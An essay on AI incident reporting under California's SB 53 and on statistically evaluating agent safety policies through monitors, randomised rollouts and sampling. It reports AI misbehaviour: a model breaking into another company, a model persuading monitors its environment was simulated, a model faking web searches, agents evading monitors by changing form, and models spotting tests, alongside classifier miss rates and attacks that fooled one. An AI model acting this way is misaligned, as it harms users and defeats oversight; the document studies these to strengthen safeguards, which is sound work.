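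The public can't obtain SB 53 incident reports through records requests. The state may share them with legislators and the governor, possibly with trade secrets removed, according to CalMatters (2025). SB 53's stated reason for the exemption is that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. A detailed account of how a model escaped its safeguards might help someone repeat the attack.

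Confidentiality prevents outside researchers from checking how a company classified an incident, or from reclassifying old reports under a new definition. The state could reduce this problem by giving a few independent researchers confidential access and publishing the totals they find. It could also publish each change to the definition in full, with its date, because these changes contain no trade secrets.

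### Should reports lead to punishment?

Governments can use incident reports to hold companies responsible for harm or to help the industry avoid repeating it. Wei and Heim examined nine American industries, including nuclear power and healthcare, and concluded that few reporting systems do both, because the two goals often require opposite designs.

The best argument for penalties is that a developer is often the only one who knows about an incident. If reporting is voluntary, the companies with the most to hide can stay out. When American rail regulators set up a confidential system for reporting close calls, only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part. Companies also exploit vague rules. During federal safety investigations, some carmakers denied that their vehicles had defects, and one later recalled vehicles for the problems investigators had identified.

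There is some evidence that mandatory reporting reduces harm. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that consumer complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1% where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Complaints were a better measure than breach reports, which the laws were bound to increase. But customers who learn of a breach may be more likely to complain, which would hide some of the benefit. Kesari also found that some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report them even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

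The best argument for protecting companies that report incidents is that investigators need candour. As Hoefer points out, a useful report may explain what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. The same facts could help someone sue or prosecute the company. A developer that fears this has reason to write as little as possible, or even to avoid investigating a suspicious event closely enough to "discover" an incident and start the 15-day reporting period.

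Aviation is the main example of the protective approach. Pilots and other staff can report safety problems to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and the aviation regulator generally can't use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. The rail scheme copied it and was also run by NASA, but it failed, so protection alone doesn't guarantee participation. Wei and Heim doubt that the model would transfer easily to AI, where companies compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical information.

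SB 53 combines the two approaches awkwardly. An earlier draft sent incident reports to the attorney general, according to a July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly. They now go to the Office of Emergency Services, but that office can pass them to other state agencies. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for failing to report an incident or for breaking its own safety framework. A candid report could therefore provide evidence for a fine, and the law has no safe harbour from penalties for companies that come forward.

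The penalty for not reporting an incident is also small. The maximum fine is $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, since large developers have revenues above $500 million. If a company thinks there is a 10% chance that anyone will discover an unreported incident, the expected fine is at most $100,000. The lawsuits and lost customers that might follow a report could cost far more. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but SB 53 does not fine them for ignoring it.

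Lawmakers could punish companies for concealing serious harm while protecting those that report near misses. Wei and Heim found a consensus in the research that people who report their own near misses should not face punishment, since no harm occurred. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. Such protection would probably increase the number of reports, so California should not introduce it on the same day as a wider definition of an incident. Otherwise nobody could tell how much of the increase came from greater candour and how much from the wider definition.

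## How should an AI developer's safety policy be evaluated?

California will see only the incidents that companies report. A developer can learn more about its own policy, because it decides when the policy starts and which customers it applies to first, and it can keep records of the sessions in which incidents may have occurred.

Suppose a developer sells a coding agent that writes and runs software on customers' computers. Under a new policy, the agent needs a person's approval before it deletes data outside its current project, sends data outside the customer's systems, or changes access permissions. Real rules for agents are similar. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes more than twenty default rules for Anthropic's coding agent, against actions such as mass-deleting cloud storage or switching off logs. In auto mode, a classifier rather than a person decides whether a risky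 action may go ahead.

### Defining the incident first

Before the policy starts, the developer has to write down what it will count as an incident. The obvious definition, "a deletion without approval", almost guarantees that the policy will appear to succeed. Once the policy requires approval for deletions, few will lack it, even if people approve harmful ones without reading the requests. They may well do so, given that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

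A better definition depends on what the user asked for. An incident is a session in which the agent took one of the three actions, the user's own instructions hadn't called for it, and it took effect. The session still counts if the user clicked "approve". It counts once, however many files the agent deletes. The developer needs a rule like this because nobody has settled when one AI incident ends and another begins, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out. Attempts that a person or a safeguard stopped are counted separately as near misses.

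The developer then registers the definition, the start date and the planned analysis in a public archive, so that outsiders can see any later change. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, when they forecast how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 would misbehave. They fixed their forecasts and statistical tests before looking at the outcomes. They later found they had registered one comparison figure as 74 incidents per 100,000 responses instead of 267.7, an error that favoured their method. Correcting it weakened the evidence that their forecasts beat an assumption of no change, from p = 0.20 to p = 0.66. Readers can see both results, neither of which is statistically significant.

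### Two monitors on the same sessions

If the developer also replaces its monitor in the week the policy starts, it can leave the old monitor running silently beside the new one and run both over stored transcripts from before the policy. It can then compare the two periods without giving up the new monitor. Chicago's police had to choose between keeping their old records for comparison and having better ones.

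Customers run one million sessions in the three months before the policy and another million in the three months after. Staff check every flag, so the table contains only confirmed incidents.

| | Old monitor | New monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Before the policy | 40 | 80 |
| After the policy | 20 | 40 |
| After ÷ before | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Without the extra scans, the developer would have only the old monitor's 40 incidents from before the policy and the new monitor's 40 from afterwards, and would conclude that the policy had achieved nothing. Each column shows that incidents fall by half when the monitor stays the same. The rows show that the new monitor detects twice as many incidents as the old one in the same sessions. Multiplying the two effects (0.5 × 2) gives the misleading ratio of 1.

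Each column is reliable only if its monitor misses the same share of incidents in both periods. Comparing the two columns is a partial check on this. If the old monitor had found only 8 incidents after the policy while the new one still found 40, the old monitor's column would show a fall of 80% and the new one's a fall of 50%. A gap too large to be chance would mean that at least one monitor had become better or worse at recognising incidents, perhaps because the policy had changed what incidents look like.

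The developer must keep both monitors unchanged. If a monitor uses a language model, this means keeping the same model version, instructions and score at which it raises a flag. The new monitor also shouldn't start blocking actions when the policy begins, or the policy's effect in the table will include incidents that the monitor prevented.

Old transcripts may no longer exist, or those that survive may be unrepresentative. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, but for up to two years if it had detected a violation. A developer that rescored such an archive a year later would find mostly sessions that its old monitor had already flagged. The new monitor could hardly find anything the old one had missed, so it would seem no better. The simplest solution is to finish the new monitor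 early and run both on every session in the months before the policy takes effect, keeping only their verdicts and the transcripts that staff need to check.

OpenAI has rescored old material in two ways. It had changed its automated graders since publishing GPT-5's system card, so Williams and colleagues used recalculated GPT-5 results when they compared GPT-5 with later models. In July 2026, OpenAI described replaying a small set of internal tasks in which an agent had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This is useful evidence about the safeguards, though the agent didn't always repeat its earlier actions, and a set of only known failures can't show how often failures happen.

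### Customers who wait

Incidents might have fallen by half for some other reason, such as a better model. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT often varied more while one model was in use than they changed from that model to the next, although updates to the system's instructions may explain some of this variation.

The developer therefore needs a comparison group. It randomly divides its customer organisations into two groups and applies the policy to one three months before the other. The numbers below come from the new monitor, and each cell covers one million sessions.

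| | Three months before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Policy group | 80 | 40 |
| Waiting group | 80 | 64 |

Incidents fell by 20% even among customers without the policy. Because customers were assigned to the policy at random, an analyst can compare the two groups in the second period. There were 40 incidents with the policy and 64 without it, a ratio of 0.625, so the policy reduced incidents by 37.5% rather than by half. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 7% to 58%.

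Randomising whole organisations is better than randomising sessions. If the rule applied to only some of a programmer's sessions, she could repeat a blocked task in another one. Some customers will also avoid the policy. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions with its coding agent start in a mode that skips permission prompts. The analysis must keep such sessions in the policy group, because people who switch off approval may take other risks, and leaving them out would make the policy look more effective than it is.

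Anthropic's own comparison of manual approval with auto mode lacked this protection. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, and had one model grade each for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Using the same grader for both was sound, but users had chosen their own mode, and the sample included only accounts that had agreed to share data. Surveillance bias is also possible. If the pipeline flagged auto-mode sessions at 2.6 times the rate of manual-approval sessions, the two modes would have had the same rate of serious harm per session (6.3 ÷ 2.4 ≈ 2.6).

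Developers often introduce changes gradually, which makes some customers wait. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for its individual and Team plans but left it optional for enterprise customers. Those groups differ too much for a fair comparison. If Anthropic had instead started with randomly chosen customers within each plan, it would have had a comparison group with little extra work. Making some customers wait would be hard to defend, though, if the developer already knew that the policy worked.

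### How many sessions?

The number of sessions needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the rate of recorded incidents without the policy and p₂ the rate with it. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. For a fall from 1 in 10,000 sessions to 1 in 20,000:

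n = 7.84 × 0.00015 ÷ 0.00005² ≈ 470,000

If the monitor misses half of all incidents, both recorded rates halve and the trial needs twice as many sessions. Either way, the evaluators can expect to record about 47 incidents in one group and 24 in the other. A developer with fewer sessions can compensate by detecting a larger share of the incidents in them.

| Without the policy, 1 session in 10,000 has an incident | Sessions per group |
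|---|---|
| Policy halves incidents, monitor finds all of them | 470,000 |
| Policy halves incidents, monitor finds half of them | 940,000 |
| Policy halves incidents, but a quarter of sessions avoid it | 910,000 |
| Policy prevents 13.6% of incidents, monitor finds all of them | 7.9 million |

The 13.6% in the last row is the share of testers who refused a clearly dangerous command in an experiment by Anthropic, a discouraging result for any policy that relies on human approval. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with the dangerous command. About 17% of testers refused it when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed.

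The testers weren't working on their own projects, so real users may be more careful. But if they aren't, requiring approval would prevent only about one incident in seven. A trial with 470,000 sessions per group would probably miss an effect that small, and the developer might wrongly conclude that approval does nothing.

Randomising organisations instead of sessions also increases the number of sessions the trial needs, because some organisations have far higher incident rates than others. If the standard deviation of those rates is as large as their average, the trial needs about 8% more sessions than the formula gives when each organisation contributes 1,000 sessions, and about 2.7 times the formula's figure when each contributes 20,000. For the same total number of sessions, a trial therefore provides better evidence with many small organisations than with a few large ones.

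### Finding what the monitors miss

Staff need to check automated flags to remove false alarms. Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, that error rate produces about 40 false alarms for every dangerous action. Human checks can greatly change a result even when cases are common. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a language model found evidence of substance misuse in 12.8% of 2,977 British police logs, but the estimate dropped to 5.0% after the researchers corrected for errors found in human review.

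Checking flags doesn't reveal the incidents that neither monitor flagged. To find those, reviewers must read a random sample of all sessions. The sample should mix sessions from both groups, with the approval prompts removed so that reviewers can't easily tell which group a session came from, as in a blinded review of hospital records. If only 1 in 10,000 sessions contains an incident, however, a reviewer would have to read 10,000 sessions, on average, to find one.

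*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a more efficient way to sample, which Pinterest uses to estimate each day what share of views on its platform go to forbidden content. Its software is more likely to pick items that many people saw or that a safety model rates as risky. It then weights each item by 1 ÷ its chance of selection, which corrects for the uneven sampling. The risk score affects which items the company examines but not whether they count as violations, so Pinterest can change how strictly it removes content and still compare its estimates over time.

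If the estimate suddenly rises, the software relabels the same sample, and experts check the items that most influenced the result before anyone accepts the rise as real. The estimate correlates only weakly with users' confirmed reports, so counting reports would have given Pinterest a different result.

Weighting helps less when the risk score misses an incident too. Suppose that one million sessions contain 100 incidents. A score marks 10,000 sessions as risky, and these include 60 of the incidents. Reviewers read 5,000 of the risky sessions and 5,000 of the others:

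| | Sessions | Incidents | Sessions reviewed | Incidents reviewers expect to find | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 10,000 | 60 | 5,000 | 30 | 2 |
| Other | 990,000 | 40 | 5,000 | 0.2 | 198 |

About four times out of five, the reviewers will find no incidents among the other sessions and estimate a total of around 60. If they find one, they will estimate around 258. The method is right on average, but a single review of this size gives an unreliable estimate of how many unsuspected incidents exist. Reviewers can read more sessions, or a language model can read them first. The second approach reduced Pinterest's labelling costs more than tenfold, but the model may miss the same incidents as the monitors.

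The evaluators can also plant known incidents among the sessions and count how many each monitor finds. This estimates each monitor's sensitivity, but the estimate depends heavily on which incidents they plant. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a stress test of auto mode with a far worse result than Anthropic's.

| Test cases for auto mode | Dangerous actions | Share missed |
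|---|---|---|
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands from the study with paid testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | 52 | 17% |
| Administrative tasks in the independent stress test | 142 | 81% |

Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" because those cases came from real work. But with 52 cases, the 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they exclude any action that nobody noticed.

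The stress test varied how clearly the user had specified the task and how much damage the agent could do. Its 81% miss rate includes actions that never reached the classifier, because Claude Code lets some actions, such as edits within a project, go ahead unchecked. The classifier still missed 70% of the risky actions that did reach it. A language model labelled which actions were risky, with some human checking, so disagreement about what counts as risky may account for part of the gap.

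None of these figures is a reliable estimate of sensitivity in ordinary use. Planted cases are more useful for checking whether sensitivity changed between periods, if the developer hasn't tuned its monitor to them. Anthropic avoided this problem in a test with the safety company Apollo Research. Apollo shared attacks that had fooled the classifier, and Anthropic strengthened it against them. Apollo then tried a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw. The strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

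### When nothing happens

If a developer finds no incidents in n independent sessions, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no incidents is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) gives the same figure for its sample of 100,000 conversations, in which a behaviour with a true rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

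The rule of three limits only the rate of incidents the monitor can recognise. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of sessions of its own coding agents over five months and found none at the highest level of severity, which covers behaviour such as coherent scheming. If there were 10 million sessions, the rate of detectable cases was below about 1 in 3.3 million. If the monitor would catch only one such case in ten, the upper limit for all cases rises to about 1 in 330,000.

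Repeated tests also provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests. Anthropic reports that none of 720 attempts to hijack its newer models with hidden instructions succeeded in auto mode. If those attempts were independent, the upper limit on the success rate would be 0.42%. But the testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each. If repetitions of a scenario tend to end the same way, the effective sample is closer to 72 and the limit closer to 4.2%.

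An upper limit on the incident rate can't be calculated without the number of sessions. In July 2026 OpenAI said it had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards since restoring access to its long-running agent several weeks earlier, but it did not say how much employees had used the agent. Even with a session count, an absence of incidents does not show that a policy worked. If 100,000 sessions before a policy and 100,000 after it all pass without an incident, the rate may have been one in a million throughout.

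Williams and colleagues used a stricter standard to look for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 GPT-5.4 responses. They assumed their audit would reliably notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. On those assumptions, they could rule out any new kind more common than about 1 in 35,000. The rule of three would have given 1 in 233,000, but only if the audit caught every case.

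### If misbehaviour changes form

A policy could lead agents to cause the same harm in a way that neither monitor detects. Suppose an agent that needs approval to delete a file overwrites it with an empty one instead. If both monitors detect only deletions, both columns of the table will show an improvement while customers lose as much data as before.

Monitors that read different evidence are less likely to share a blind spot than an old and a new version of one monitor. Auto mode's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's reasoning. Anthropic's monitors that read the reasoning would have missed only the Mythos 5 break-in, because they accepted the model's written claims that its surroundings were simulated. The auto-mode classifier would have blocked that break-in but would mostly have failed to block the one by an internal research model.

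People can also notice failures that automated monitors miss. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Sheahan's method of searching users' reactions for unfamiliar failures could help find such cases, since a customer may complain about missing data even if no monitor flagged the cause. The policy can also affect what users report, because approval prompts draw their attention to what the agent is doing.

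If the monitors, users and human reviewers all missed the misbehaviour, the evaluation would wrongly show that the policy had worked, and no statistical adjustment could correct the error.

### Behaviour under test

Models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own behaviour and asked it to identify the tests. It classified at least 98.9% of the sessions from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations.

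This is the best reason to measure the main outcome in customers' ordinary sessions. The planted cases avoid this problem because they can be finished transcripts, in which the agent can no longer change its behaviour.

Before release, a developer can use the method that Williams and colleagues tested. They took the beginnings of recent conversations and had the new model write the next response. GPT-5.2 classified only 5.1% of the resulting conversations as tests. For types of forbidden content whose real rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual sets of difficult prompts.

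The simulation was much less reliable at predicting how often some behaviours would occur. For example, the model sometimes used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. Agents' environments are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and services that keep changing. A simulation can help a developer decide whether to release a model, but it can't replace the trial with real customers.

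### Sessions the developer may not keep

Privacy limits this evaluation in ways that better statistics cannot fix. Some business customers have agreements under which the developer stores none of their data. Williams and colleagues used conversations only from people who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and excluded enterprise customers, developers using OpenAI's API, and conversations with attached files. Similar exclusions in a trial of coding agents would remove many of the customers with the most to lose.

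The developer could run both monitors during a session and keep only their verdicts. That would preserve the comparison between the two groups, but staff could not check the flags, and nobody could rescore the sessions with a later monitor. The evaluators should therefore compare customers who allow only verdicts to be kept with those who share transcripts. If flags fall by a similar proportion in both sets of customers, the result probably applies more widely. Otherwise, it applies only to customers whose sessions staff could check.

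### Does AI have an equivalent of murder?

Few harms from AI agents are as hard to hide as a murder. Even a break-in at another company is a weak anchor outcome, since Anthropic's model committed one in January and Anthropic did not find it until August 2026.

Better candidates come from records that someone else keeps for another purpose:

| Possible anchor outcome | Who records it | Main weakness |
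|---|---|---|
| Customer restores data from a backup | Customer or cloud provider | Most restores have other causes |
| Customer's service goes down | Customer and its users | An agent can do serious harm without causing an outage |
| Customer cancels stolen passwords or keys | Customer's security staff | Staff may never notice the theft |

With randomised groups, nobody has to determine what caused each event, because unrelated causes should affect both groups equally. Those causes still make the policy's effect harder to detect. If agents cause 5% of all restores and the policy halves that share, total restores fall by only 2.5%. Detecting that would take roughly 25,000 restores in each group.

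An anchor outcome of this kind could reveal a large failure, such as restores rising sharply while the monitors record fewer incidents, but it could rarely confirm a modest success. The objection is right on this point, and the evaluation has to rely on the monitors more than a study of policing relies on police records.

### Catastrophes

A catastrophe that occurs once in every 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. A trial would need about 470 million conversations per group to detect a policy that halved this rate, and about 47 catastrophes would occur in the group without the policy. No developer could justify such a trial, so evaluators have to infer a policy's effect on catastrophes from something more common.

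Near misses and smaller incidents may have different causes from serious ones, which would make them an imperfect substitute. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: it goes further than the user wanted, it makes an honest mistake, someone hijacks it with hidden instructions, or it pursues a goal of its own. The company tuned its classifier to the first two because it had real examples of them. A policy could prevent most accidental deletions and do nothing about an agent deliberately working against its user. Counting incidents by cause would at least show which kinds had become rarer.

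It also helps to check whether serious incidents fall along with minor ones. In Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level tested. If the comparison was fair, this is some reason to expect a benefit beyond the most common accidents. It is still a guess that the pattern extends from incidents like a damaged database to a disaster that has never happened.

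Evaluators can also test the safeguard under conditions where a catastrophe might occur. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the situations where misbehaviour is likely, then correcting for the uneven sampling. They warn that old conversations may not reveal dangers that come with a model's new abilities. Attack tests measure how often a safeguard fails when someone tries to defeat it. Neither method measures how often dangerous situations will arise, so neither can establish how many catastrophes a policy prevents.

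### Who could run it?

Only the developer can assign its customers to groups and run both monitors on their sessions, but it also has the most to gain from a good result. An outside auditor could draw the random groups, keep the planted cases secret, and confirm that nobody altered the monitors during the trial. The auditor's reviewers could read the random sample without knowing which customers were under the policy.

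Researchers without access to a company's records can do much less. Sheahan and Carroll tested whether WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, could predict how often OpenAI's models misbehave in real use. On average, the predictions were within a factor of about three. But for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest, so public conversations are a poor basis for evaluating a policy on agents.

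A regulator could require developers to register their definitions in advance and keep both monitors' verdicts. It could also combine trials that are too small on their own. Five developers with 100,000 sessions per group would together exceed the 470,000 needed to detect a halving of incidents. The developers would have to use the same definition of an incident. The regulator should compare the two groups within each company before combining the results, so that differences between the companies' monitors aren't mistaken for effects of the policy.
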